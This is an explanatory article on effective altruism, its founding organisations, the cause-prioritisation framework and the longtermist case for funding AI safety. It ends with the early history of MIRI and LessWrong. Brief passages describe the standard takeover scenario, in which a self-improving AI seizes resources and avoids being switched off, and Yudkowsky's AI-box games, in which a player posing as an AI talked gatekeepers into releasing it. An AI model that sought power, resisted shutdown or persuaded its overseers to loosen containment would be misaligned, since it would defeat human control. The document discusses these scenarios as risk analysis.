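# Effective altruism and the organisations it produced to work on existential risk from artificial general intelligence

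## What is effective altruism, and how did it begin?

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reason to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and the community of people who attempt it. The movement began in the late 2000s, when a few Oxford philosophers and a group of friends in the finance industry separately set out to learn where a donation would help most. Global health still receives about half of the money the movement directs. Members also work on the suffering of farmed animals and on catastrophes that could wipe out or permanently cripple humanity. Within about fifteen years, many of them had come to see advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as the most urgent of those dangers. They founded, funded and staffed a network of organisations to work on it.

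### Singer and the drowning child

The philosophical starting point is an article that Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher, wrote in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made refugees of at least nine million people in East Bengal. By his figures it would cost £464 million to keep them alive for a year, roughly £50 a head, and the whole world had so far given about £65 million. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued that well-off people who sent nothing were doing wrong. He needed very little to get there:

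1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do so.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering by giving to relief funds, and much of what they would otherwise buy has no comparable importance.

It follows that they ought to give. To show how ordinary the second premise is, Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. He ought to wade in and pull the child out, because getting his clothes muddy hardly matters compared with a death.

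Almost everyone agrees that you should save the child drowning in the pond, but Singer's principle has other implications that are harder to accept. On this principle, it makes no difference whether the child is ten yards or ten thousand miles away, or how many other people could help. Singer considered a donor who reasons that he owes only £5 because £5 from everyone would be enough. That would be true if everyone gave £5, but they don't, so a larger gift still prevents suffering that would otherwise happen. The principle also turns some of what we call charity into duty. Most people would call it generous to give money to famine relief instead of buying clothes to look well dressed, but Singer's principle implies that buying the clothes is wrong.

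Singer gave two versions of the second premise. The strong version, given above, could oblige people to keep giving until another pound would hurt them as much as it helped a refugee. The weaker version requires us to prevent only very bad things, and only when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. He thought his argument needed only the weaker version.

He also answered the objection that a morality this strict would collapse because nobody would obey it. He replied that what people are willing to do depends heavily on what those around them do and expect. Giving away half of one's income seems absurd, for example, where giving 5 per cent is considered very generous.

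Another objection is that a passer-by is unlikely to meet more than one drowning child in a lifetime, whereas there are always more very poor people to help. A closer comparison might be an endless row of ponds with a child in each. Many people think the rescuer is allowed to stop at some point. The qualified principle seems to permit this, since spending a whole life on rescue means giving up a good deal that matters. But each rescue requires only a small sacrifice, and the principle's wording doesn't specify whether to judge the sacrifices separately or add them up over a lifetime.

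### Four organisations

The third premise is a factual claim, and Singer spent little of his article on it. He assumed that expert observers could direct aid well. GiveWell's founders took up the question of which fund deserved the money, apparently without drawing much on philosophy. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, eight friends in finance were trying to choose charities in their spare time and found almost no public information about what worked. They asked private foundations to share what they had learned, but the foundations refused. In 2007 two of the friends, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former co-workers and began doing the research full time.

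GiveWell studies charities, publishes its reasoning and directs donors to the programmes it thinks do the most good per dollar. The philosopher Theodore Lechterman told the news agency AFP that earlier charity ratings had looked at overheads and executive pay. Donors can learn little from those figures about whether a charity makes anyone better off.

In 2009 Toby Ord, a philosopher in Oxford who had read Singer, decided to give a large part of his income to effective charities. Friends and colleagues wanted to do something similar, and that November he launched Giving What We Can. The organisation names its founders as Ord, his wife Bernadette Young, then training as a physician, and William MacAskill, another philosopher. Members promise to give away at least a tenth of their income. By the organisation's count, 64 people joined in the first year and pledged $21 million between them. Joining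 puts people among others for whom giving a tenth is normal, which is a practical answer to the point about expectations.

The third organisation, 80,000 Hours, applied the same thinking to careers. Benjamin Todd and MacAskill founded it in 2011, at first under the name High Impact Careers. The later name refers to the approximate number of hours in a working life, based on 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. The organisation researches which problems most need people and gives individuals free career advice.

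By then the Oxford groups needed a legal body so that they could hire staff, and they also had no good name for themselves. MacAskill recalls in *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* that the usual label was the joking "super-hardcore do-gooder". On 5 December 2011, some seventeen people voted on a name for the umbrella charity. The shortlist included High Impact Alliance, Big Visions Network and Rational Altruist Community, and Centre for Effective Altruism won clearly. The founders meant the charity to be a legal shell with no public face, and MacAskill thought the phrase "effective altruism" was too abstract to catch on. Within about eighteen months, Singer had used it in a widely seen TED talk and it had become the name of the movement.

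### What members commit themselves to

The first principle is *impartiality*, which comes directly from Singer. It means that a given amount of suffering counts the same whether the person lives next door or on another continent. Members disagree about its scope. Many extend it to animals, and some to people not yet born.

Effective altruists also aim to do as much good as possible per unit of resource. They ask how much an extra pound or hour would achieve at one charity compared with anywhere else, rather than only whether the charity helps. In his 2026 column *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Singer recounts that the early Oxford members concluded that some charities are hundreds of times more effective than others. If that is right, £100 given to the best charity does more good than £10,000 given to the worst, so the choice of charity matters more than the amount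 given.

Members also try to stay open about which cause to support. Most donors start with a cause, often because of an illness in the family or a school they attended, and look for a good charity within it. Effective altruists are supposed to compare causes too, which the movement calls cause prioritisation. It calls a broad problem such as global health a cause area. This openness explains how people who began with malaria could end up working on AI and still see it as the same project.

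The last commitment is to *counterfactual* thinking, which measures an action's impact as the difference between what happens and what would have happened without it. The Conversation's *What's effective altruism?* says that effective altruists favour charities that can protect a child from malaria for about $7. Effective altruists don't claim that this saves a life for $7, because most of those children would have survived anyway. Singer cites GiveWell's own totals of over $2.6 billion given to the organisations it recommends and an estimated 340,000 lives saved or still to be saved, which works out to about $7,600 a life. That figure is rough, since some of the money had other aims.

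The best-known practice to come out of effective altruism is the *10% Pledge*. According to the EA Forum, it commits people to donate at least 10 per cent of their income each year in the way they think will do the most good. This is much less than Singer's strong principle would require, and much easier to agree to. In 2022, the University of Oxford (2022) reported that the pledge had more than 7,000 members in 95 countries, who had promised over $2.5 billion across their careers. Members' recorded donations passed $500 million only recently, according to Giving What We Can (2026), as the number of pledges reached 10,000.

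*Earning to give* is more contentious. A graduate who takes a job at a charity usually displaces another applicant who would have done it nearly as well, so she may add little. If she goes into banking and gives away half her salary, her donations are probably all extra, because the banker she displaced would have kept the money. 80,000 Hours promoted this path heavily in its early years. According to the EA Forum, it shifted from around 2015 towards direct work, especially in research, advocacy and policy.

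The most famous person to follow this path was Sam Bankman-Fried, who said he went into finance to make a fortune he could give away, and who is now serving 25 years in prison for fraud. Amy Schiller, a fundraiser and academic interviewed for AP's *Peter Singer, a champion of effective altruism, brings his giving movement*, objects to the idea even when the money is earned honestly. She thinks it justifies any profitable activity as long as the right people hold the proceeds, including activity that may cause the problems the donations are meant to fix.

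### A question or an ideology?

In *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, MacAskill told Mounk that effective altruism means taking the world's big problems seriously, asking how one can do the most good with one's time or money, and then trying to do it. He said people confuse this with more controversial ideas such as utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is always the one that produces the most well-being. Someone can ask his question and still hold that lying is wrong whatever the benefits. On this reading, effective altruism is a field of inquiry with no required doctrine. A member quoted in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), whom the agency met at a conference in October 2026, described the movement as "values-based" and not "identity-based".

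Outsiders mostly do not accept this. An Economist leader, republished in India by the Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, calls effective altruism an "ethical doctrine" that turns right conduct into an optimisation problem and plays down duties such as keeping promises or looking after one's family. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* describes a "totalizing moral structure" that flatters the rich and rests on an unstated assumption that good done to one person can be objectively weighed against good done to another. In September 2026 a senior Pentagon official called it an "ideology".

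The critics have a point that MacAskill's question itself rests on substantive moral views, even if many people share them. To ask it, one must already accept that benefits to strangers are comparable and that comparing them should guide what one does. Schiller gives the example of a children's theatre troupe in a rural community, which serves few people but may transform their lives. A donor who supports the troupe because it is hers, and would never compare it with bed nets, is not asking MacAskill's question.

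Although the idea of effective altruism may be only a question, its community also presents newcomers with a set of favoured conclusions. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises a survey in which the best predictor of someone's priorities, by a wide margin, was how engaged they were with the movement. Highly engaged people rated AI risks and animal welfare higher, while the less engaged leaned towards climate change and global poverty. This may be because longer study of the arguments leads people to the same answers, or because those who doubt the answers drift away, and a survey of this kind cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

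### A movement without a leader

Nobody runs effective altruism, and it has no membership roll or official spokesperson. The Centre for Effective Altruism, headed by Zachary Robinson, supports the movement but does not direct it. Shared institutions hold the movement together, and the Centre runs several of them.

The Centre for Effective Altruism's EA Global conferences began in 2015, and local organisers have run smaller ones, called EAGx, since 2016. The Centre relaunched the EA Forum in 2018, where members publish research, announce projects and criticise one another at length. Quartz's *Effective Altruism is trying to save the world from the robot apocalypse*, written when the movement was more than a decade old, put the number of local groups at nearly 400, many of them connected to leading universities or technology hubs. The Centre has put particular effort into the student groups.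 In 2022 it gave 208 university organisers eight weeks of mentoring each, according to its *About CEA*. Its staff speak of an "engagement funnel", which fairly describes how many people get involved. A student might join a discussion course, go to a conference, take advice from 80,000 Hours and then apply to one of the movement's funders for a grant.

Giving What We Can incubated The Life You Can Save, Singer's anti-poverty charity, and 80,000 Hours incubated Animal Charity Evaluators, which evaluates animal charities in roughly the way GiveWell evaluates health charities. Giving What We Can has been legally independent of the Centre since August 2024.

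The largest grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, has a similar history. Its *About Us* page traces its origin to a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy separated from GiveWell in 2017 and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

Moore (2026), a memo by Lucas Moore of Giving What We Can, counts more than 70 organisations that find or fund good uses for donations. Only nine of them have at least three full-time staff working on evaluation or grantmaking. Founders Pledge is almost the only public evaluator of charities that work on AI risk, so small donors who care about AI mostly have to trust a grantmaker, whereas those who care about malaria can look up GiveWell's reasoning.

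### Size and money

The movement is small. The best estimate, now old, is that it had about 6,500 active members in 2020, with a plausible range of 4,700 to 10,000, according to the forum discussion *What is the size of the EA community?*. Rethink Priorities, which made the estimate, put the highly engaged core at 2,315. That figure is less precise than it looks, because it was calculated from 926 such people in a survey and a guess that the survey had reached 40 per cent of them. More people have looser ties to the movement. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* reports roughly 20,000 donors and pledgers, who record over $80 million in gifts a year, and the Centre for Effective Altruism says participation in its programmes grew again in 2025 after two years of decline.

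The movement directs a lot of money for its small size. GiveWell alone directed $427 million in its 2025 financial year, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*. Moore roughly estimates, with help from an AI model, how the money moved in 2025 was divided among causes, but his percentages don't all add up to 100.

| Share of money moved | Global health | Global catastrophic risks | Animal welfare | Climate change |
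|---|---|---|---|---|
| All organisations | about 50% | about 30% | about 10% | about 5% |
| Coefficient Giving | about 35% | about 50% | about 10% | not listed |
| GiveWell | 100% | none | none | none |
| Everyone else | about 40% | about 20% | about 10% | about 20% |

Coefficient Giving and GiveWell account for around four-fifths of the total, so the top row mostly reflects the decisions of two organisations. Robinson told AFP that global health has received much more money than AI for many years. Moore's figures support him, especially since the money for catastrophic risks also covers pandemics and nuclear war. The figures therefore don't fit the common picture of effective altruism as a campaign about AI. Members' opinions were similarly split in a 2024 survey that Singer cites. Of some 1,850 respondents, 61 per cent would have put the movement's resources into the present suffering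 of people and animals, and 35 per cent favoured long-term causes, which then included AI safety.

### The vocabulary of catastrophe

A *global catastrophic risk* is a danger of worldwide harm. The most extreme are *existential risks*, which threaten human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A plague that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe but probably not an existential one, since civilisation could recover.

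*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Definitions vary in how capable the system must be, so people who disagree about when AGI will arrive may be using different definitions. *AI safety* is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI. Members of the movement use the term mainly for work on very capable future systems. *Field-building* is their term for getting more skilled people into this work through courses, fellowships, grants and offices.

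*Longtermism* is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Its defenders argue that if distance in miles doesn't matter morally, distance in years shouldn't either, and that far more people may live in the future than are alive now. Many effective altruists reject longtermism or give it little weight. Singer has often said that some members pay too much attention to the risk of extinction from AI, though he thinks controlling the technology is no longer only a long-term question.

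Effective altruism shares many members with the *rationalist community*, though rationalists set out to reason better and effective altruists to do more good. The rationalist community formed online and in the San Francisco Bay Area around the forum LessWrong and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky. Since the 2000s he has argued that an AI far more intelligent than people might kill everyone. Early contact between rationalists and effective altruists complicates the history of the name "effective altruism". When MacAskill published his account of the Oxford vote, readers replied that Yudkowsky had written "effective altruist" in 2007, and that a page called EffectiveAltruism had been on the wiki of SL4, a futurist mailing list, since January 2003.

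## How does the movement's reasoning lead from malaria nets to AI?

GiveWell can rank two malaria charities because both aim at the same result and researchers have measured how well bed nets work. Comparing malaria with factory farming or nuclear war is harder, because the benefits come in different units and nobody can run a trial on preventing a war. Effective altruists therefore compare causes by how big each problem is, how easy it is to make progress on, and how much money and labour it already gets. Open Philanthropy came up with this framework. 80,000 Hours later turned it into a formula, with help from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005.

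### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

A donor choosing a cause wants to know how much good an extra dollar would do there. Hardly anyone can estimate that directly, so 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks it into three parts. An EA Forum post, *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework*, writes them as ratios:

- Scale = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
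- Tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

When the three factors are multiplied, the share of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources cancel out, leaving the good done per extra dollar. The formula is true by definition, so it favours one cause over another only through the estimates put into it.

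Scale is how much better the world would be without the problem. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of the problem that would go away if the world doubled its spending on it. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, doubling spending might cut the damage by 10 to 100 per cent where progress is easy, but by only 1 per cent where it is slow. Neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar would increase existing spending. An extra million dollars is a 2 per cent increase for a field that spends $50 million, but only about 0.0003 per cent for global health, which gets about $300 billion a year by 80,000 Hours' figures.

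Here is an invented example with two problems, A and B. The last column shows B again after donors have discovered it.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Problem B, well funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of solving it completely | 10 million units | 100 million units | 100 million units |
| Share solved by doubling resources | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Current yearly spending | $1 billion | $50 million | $1 billion |
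| Increase from an extra $1 million | 0.1% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Share solved by that $1 million | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.001% |
| Good done by that $1 million | 1,000 units | 20,000 units | 1,000 units |

Problem B is ten times as big as A and ten times as hard, so those differences cancel. B's advantage comes entirely from its small budget and disappears once spending on it reaches $1 billion.

The table uses a linear approximation, in which a 2 per cent increase in resources achieves a fiftieth of what a doubling would. 80,000 Hours thinks returns are more likely to be logarithmic, with each doubling achieving about as much as the last. Logarithmic returns would raise all three results by roughly 40 per cent and hardly change the comparison. They also mean that each extra dollar achieves less as a field grows. The first doubling of B's budget costs $50 million and solves about 1 per cent of the problem,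 while the doubling from $500 million to $1 billion costs $500 million for about the same gain.

So a cause can stop being the best use of the next dollar even if nobody misjudged its importance. Mass immunisation of children is extremely effective, but governments and large foundations already pay for it, and 80,000 Hours thinks a new donor can probably do better elsewhere. To keep its 20-fold lead at $1 billion, B would have to turn out 20 times as important or as tractable as donors first thought, which can happen if, for instance, researchers find a method that works. The Future of Humanity Institute tried to follow this logic in its own research. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that its staff looked for overlooked topics, showed that progress was possible and moved on once others had taken them up.

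Neglect is a good sign only if other people are ignoring the problem for bad reasons. Ageing lies behind almost two-thirds of the world's ill health, and few institutes work on its causes, partly because many scientists think ageing is very hard to stop. The framework also makes narrowly defined problems look more pressing. "Malaria" will rank above "global health" because malaria is one of the most promising parts of global health.

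The estimates are rough, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. It scores problems on a logarithmic scale, where two points mean a factor of ten, and has reasonable confidence in a ranking only when the gap is at least four points, or a hundredfold. By that rule, the 20-fold gap between A and B would be too small to rank them with reasonable confidence. 80,000 Hours also doesn't believe the scores that imply one problem is 10,000 times better to work on than another.

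### Five premises

Users of the framework have to decide for themselves whose welfare counts when they assess scale. 80,000 Hours assesses it mainly by asking what matters most for future generations. A donor who cared only about people alive today could use the same formula and get a different ranking.

With future generations included, the case for working on AI needs five premises:

1. People who will live in the future matter as much as people alive now.
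2. There may be very many of them.
3. Human extinction would be irreversible.
4. Advanced AI could cause extinction, or something as bad.
5. Work done now can make that less likely.

Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, developed the argument with MacAskill. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), they defend a stronger claim than ordinary longtermism. They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, such as where to give money or which career to choose, the best options are those that are best for the far future, meaning everything from roughly a century onwards. They also argue that most of the good these options do will come in that period.

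Greaves and MacAskill treat the first premise, that welfare matters equally whenever it occurs, as close to essential. If we discounted welfare by even 1 per cent for each year of delay, a death a thousand years from now would count for about one twenty-thousandth of a death today, and the far future would barely affect the calculation. Nearly all moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting. Economists are more divided. In a survey of specialists that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38 per cent agreed with a zero rate.

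The second premise is about the expected number of future lives, which is the average across possible futures, weighted by how likely each one is. The smallest estimate Greaves and MacAskill use is 100 trillion lives, based on ten billion people a century for a million years. Their main estimate is a trillion trillion, which allows for the possibility that humanity settles other planets or that conscious digital minds exist. Unlikely but very large futures can dominate such an average. A 50 per cent chance that nobody lives after us only halves it, but a 1 per cent chance of a trillion people a century for 100 million years makes the smallest estimate a hundred times larger. Most of the huge numbers in longtermist writing come from outcomes that the writers themselves think unlikely.

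The third premise addresses the doubt that we can affect the far future at all. The effects of most actions fade or become impossible to trace, and Greaves and MacAskill accept this of many decisions. But extinction would be permanent, because humanity would not evolve again. They call it a *persistent state*, meaning one that the world stays in for an extremely long time after entering it. Survival is also fairly persistent, so an action that changes the odds of extinction has effects that don't fade.

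In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) had used this point to overturn a utilitarian argument for rushing technology. He calculated that the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, could support so many people that every second's delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Whether settlement happens still matters far more than when, because galaxies last for billions of years and human decisions could delay it by only decades. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, longtermists now typically use the phrase for the loss from extinction, whereas Bostrom meant the loss from delay.

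The argument becomes specific to AI only with its fourth premise. In the standard scenario, developers build a system about as capable as a person, including at designing AI, and it improves itself until it far exceeds human ability. The system then has a reason to take control, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without people who might switch it off.

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) put the total chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He gave "unaligned artificial intelligence" about one in ten, though *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* objects that he never says precisely what the term covers. He estimated about one in a thousand each for nuclear war and climate change, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). Ord thought either was much more likely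 to kill billions of people than to end humanity. A longtermist looks mainly at the chance of a permanent end, so AI ranks far above a danger that might well kill more people this century.

His figures are one philosopher's judgements. Greaves and MacAskill also cite a survey of 352 AI researchers in which the median answer was 5 per cent. They base their own argument on a much lower chance, 0.1 per cent over the coming century, which they think even a very cautious person should accept.

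### What $100 buys

For the fifth premise, Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of the AI catastrophes that would otherwise happen. One per cent of 0.1 per cent is one in 100,000. They did similar calculations for asteroids and pandemics and compared the results with bed nets, which they took to save one life for about $4,000. The table gives the expected number of lives saved per $100, for three estimates of how many people will live in the future.

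| Expected lives saved per $100 | 100 trillion future people | A million trillion | A trillion trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

If the future is as large as the last column assumes, every option in the table beats bed nets and the details hardly matter. In the first column, which doesn't depend on space settlement or digital minds, only AI beats bed nets, by 4,000 to one. AI also has the least evidence behind it. Astronomers can count asteroids and estimate the cost of a telescope, but Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work.

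Greaves and MacAskill describe assumptions that would reverse the result. If the future holds only 100 trillion people, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001 per cent, and $1 billion removes only 0.001 per cent of that chance, then $100 spent on reducing the risk saves 0.001 lives, far fewer than the same money spent on bed nets. They consider this combination unreasonable but admit that this is contentious. No existing measurement rules it out.

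Their argument also depends on AI safety being neglected. At the time, they described Open Philanthropy as the only major foundation focused on the problem, and it was spending under $30 million a year. They weren't sure that strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, likewise say the standard case concerns the present marginal value of reducing a small set of risks. Applying the 2021 argument today therefore requires current spending figures, as with Problem B.

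### If only the living count

Giving future people equal weight doesn't settle whether it would be a loss if they never existed. On a *person-affecting* view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist can't be worse off, so extinction would be terrible for those who die in it but not for the trillions who would have followed.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that AI could ruin the future without causing extinction. A system that took over might settle the galaxy with a vast workforce of conscious AIs. Or a dictator who got superintelligent AI first might use it to police his subjects, then leave power to an AI that shared his ideology and never died. Huge numbers of beings would exist in both cases, and work done now could affect how well their lives go. On strict person-affecting views, even this argument fails, because the better future would contain different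 individuals from the worse one, so nobody benefits. Greaves and MacAskill think this reasoning goes too far. Any climate policy also alters who will be born, but hardly anyone concludes that we may ignore the harm climate change does to later generations.

This is a fair reply to the philosophical objection, but it makes the case for working on AI risk more speculative. It replaces the simple danger that everyone dies with scenarios that depend on how a ruler or an AI would run the world for millions of years. One of these scenarios also depends on whether machines can be conscious.

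A simpler reply is to count only the people alive today, of whom there are about 8 billion. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 of them in expectation. Saving 8,000 lives through malaria charities would cost $40 million at $5,000 a life, a price between the $4,000 that Greaves and MacAskill used and the roughly $7,600 implied by GiveWell's totals. A donor who cares only about people alive today should therefore be willing to pay up to $40 million for that reduction in extinction risk.

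This argument doesn't depend on space settlement, digital minds or a theory about potential people, but it works only if a donor can reduce the risk by one in a million for less than $40 million. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimates imply that $1 billion lowers the risk by ten in a million, so each one-in-a-million cut costs $100 million and bed nets are two and a half times better. If we use Ord's estimate of one in ten for the risk and keep everything else the same, the cost falls to $1 million and AI safety is 40 times better than bed nets.

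A $1 billion programme would have to lower the risk by at least one in 40,000 to match bed nets. If the risk is as high as Ord thought, the programme needs to remove only a four-thousandth of it. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, it needs to remove a fortieth. People who agree entirely about ethics can disagree about which of these is realistic, and no experiment will settle it. Researchers can test whether a safety technique makes today's systems behave better, but they have to guess how much that lowers the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

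The calculation also somewhat overstates the case for working on AI risk. Many of today's 8 billion people would have died of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century, and Ord's figure covers existential catastrophes in general, some of which would leave people alive.

Bostrom had considered the person-affecting view in 2003 and reached a similarly moderate conclusion. Extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each living person. This made it a disaster of roughly the same order as poverty and disease, so reducing the risk was very important but did not override everything else. He added that if advanced technology could halt ageing within the lifetime of people now alive, they would lose a great deal by waiting for it. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh the risk that people die in a catastrophe against the near certainty that they die of old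 age, which is a reason to develop technology faster. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible, whoever lives them, should always choose safety over speed.

### Tiny chances

Accepting the far-future argument usually means giving up a fairly certain good for a very unlikely but enormous one. In Greaves and MacAskill's example, you can either save a thousand lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a million trillion. The gamble saves a thousand times more lives in expectation, but if you take it, a thousand people will almost certainly die and no one will be saved. Philosophers call a theory *fanatical* if it always requires such a gamble, however small the chance, as long as the prize is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

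The first of their two replies is that rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks, as the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in 2020. Beckstead and Thomas describe a series of bets that starts with a large, certain benefit. Each bet is very slightly less likely to pay off than the one before it, but pays far more. Each step seems sensible, yet the series ends with a minute chance of a gigantic prize. The only way to avoid ending there is to refuse, at some point, a tiny drop in probability no matter how much larger the prize becomes, which also seems wrong.

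They also reply that the probabilities aren't that small. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet. They estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, ten times the cyclist's risk.

This reasoning works better for governments and very rich foundations than for ordinary donors. On the same estimates, a gift of $10,000 lowers the risk by one in ten billion. The donor can be practically certain that it will change nothing, while $10,000 spent on bed nets would save about two lives. Greaves and MacAskill concede that the probabilities may be too small at this level. They still lean towards trusting the calculation, because psychologists have found that intuitions about very low probabilities are unreliable. That finding is a reason to doubt the intuition that the gamble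 is a mistake, but it doesn't make the gamble intuitively appealing.

### Can anyone foresee the effects?

Another objection is that we are clueless about the long run. Any action, even a shopping trip, can change who meets whom, and so who is born centuries from now. Greaves and MacAskill think these accidental effects cancel out in expectation, since we have no reason to expect them to be good rather than bad. They think funding AI safety research is different because it is aimed at a particular result. They consider it too pessimistic to say that such research is no more likely to succeed than to backfire.

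This is easier to accept for research than for other efforts to make AI safer. The Economist leader republished in the Hindustan Times says that effective altruists helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic because they thought people who understood the danger should control the technology, but that they probably sped AI up by creating more competition. If so, they acted on a definite aim and may still have increased the risk they meant to reduce.

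Greaves and MacAskill raise a harder version of the problem themselves. They imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would have had no idea that science would transform the world and might have tried to improve the distant future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force. We may be overlooking something as important as science. Greaves and MacAskill answer that whether a decision is rational depends on what the person knows when making it, and that a careful person can leave some probability for possibilities nobody has thought of. This would show that the medieval longtermists were reasonable, but not that they did any good, which is what a donor hopes for.

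They also point out that someone who is unsure what to do could pay for research on that question, or invest the money until a better opportunity appears. To defeat their argument, a critic would have to say that these options are useless too. This reply is strong for the far future in general but weaker for AI, because if powerful systems arrive within a few decades or sooner, the best time to act may pass before the research or the investment produces anything useful.

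### Does the arithmetic lead somewhere repugnant?

The Hindustan Times leader also attacks the method as a whole. If welfare adds up, it argues, a world of trillions of people whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a world of billions with very good lives. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. The leader notes that some effective altruists value insects above humans in aggregate, because there are so many insects. It argues that an argument that leads to intolerable conclusions must contain a mistake, even if nobody can find it.

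Greaves and MacAskill start by assuming that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare, which leads to Parfit's conclusion. But they say they use this assumption mainly to keep the sums simple. The case for preventing a bad AI takeover also works on theories that give priority to the worst off, that are averse to risk, or that attach no value to creating extra people. The version of the case that counts only the living avoids Parfit's conclusion, since the number of people is fixed. So someone can reject Parfit's conclusion and still worry about AI, but they lose the astronomical scale of the stakes, and with it the claim that AI must come before almost everything else.

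A related complaint is that longtermism tells us to neglect people who are suffering now. In the blog essay *Against longtermism*, a critic read an earlier version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper as saying that we should simply ignore what our actions do in the next 100 to 1,000 years. The 2021 paper instead concludes that the far-future benefits available without net harm in the near future are many times larger than the best near-future benefits available. But a donor with a limited budget who accepts this conclusion will give little or nothing to malaria charities, so a child who needs a bed net is no better off than if the donor had ignored her.

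Greaves and MacAskill also argue that their conclusion doesn't depend on judging acts only by their results. They say that when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and the act breaks no serious moral rule, people ought to choose one of the best options. Giving to an AI safety organisation instead of a malaria charity meets these conditions, but lying, stealing or killing for the sake of the future would not. The Economist's writers fear that people who believe they are acting for trillions of others will stop caring about the rights of those around them. Greaves and MacAskill's argument doesn't remove this fear, because those same people will decide which rules are serious.

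Some philosophers think that a tiny improvement in each of a trillion people's prospects can't outweigh saving one person's life, however large the total. Greaves and MacAskill reply that we already accept adding up small benefits in other cases. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could improve any other individual's prospects only slightly, and so can a voter, but many of us think that the Briton should fight and the voter should vote. Greaves and MacAskill admit that neither has to give up a chance to save many identified people. A donor who moves money from bed nets to AI safety comes closer to giving up such a chance, although nobody can say in advance which child the net would have saved.

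## How did AI risk become a leading cause between 2000 and 2022?

People who feared advanced AI were talking to GiveWell from its first year. In 2007 Karnofsky met Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman, among others, who pointed him to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* and told him that AI was an especially important risk to work on. He came to agree about eight years later. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he calls them "pre-effective-altruists", because the movement had no name yet and altruism didn't seem to be their main interest.

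Many of the people who made AI a leading cause in effective altruism had been worried about it all along. They came from two older groups, one around Yudkowsky and one around Bostrom, which gradually grew together with the charity evaluators. Karnofsky's path was closer to the usual account, in which effective altruists started with malaria and reasoned their way to AI.

### Yudkowsky's institute and LessWrong

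Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, its official purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2007 it shifted its mission towards reducing the danger from unfriendly AI. Karnofsky had the impression in those years that the staff still thought they might build AGI themselves, well ahead of anyone else. Peter Thiel, an investor, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, were important early funders. In 2013 the organisation sold the "Singularity" name and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

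In one of its unusual early experiments, Yudkowsky tested whether people could keep a dangerous AI safely locked in a computer. He played the AI in a conversation and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to let him out. He succeeded twice in 2002 and again in 2005, when the gatekeeper was Shulman. Three games between acquaintances prove little about real systems, but they suggest that a person who has agreed to keep the AI locked up can still be persuaded to release it.

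Yudkowsky found a much larger audience through blogs. In November 2006 Robin Hanson, an economist and research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, started a group blog called Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky's posts there became the starting material for LessWrong, which opened in 2009. Most of these posts were about how to reason well, so people looking for advice on thinking also came across the case for worrying about AI.

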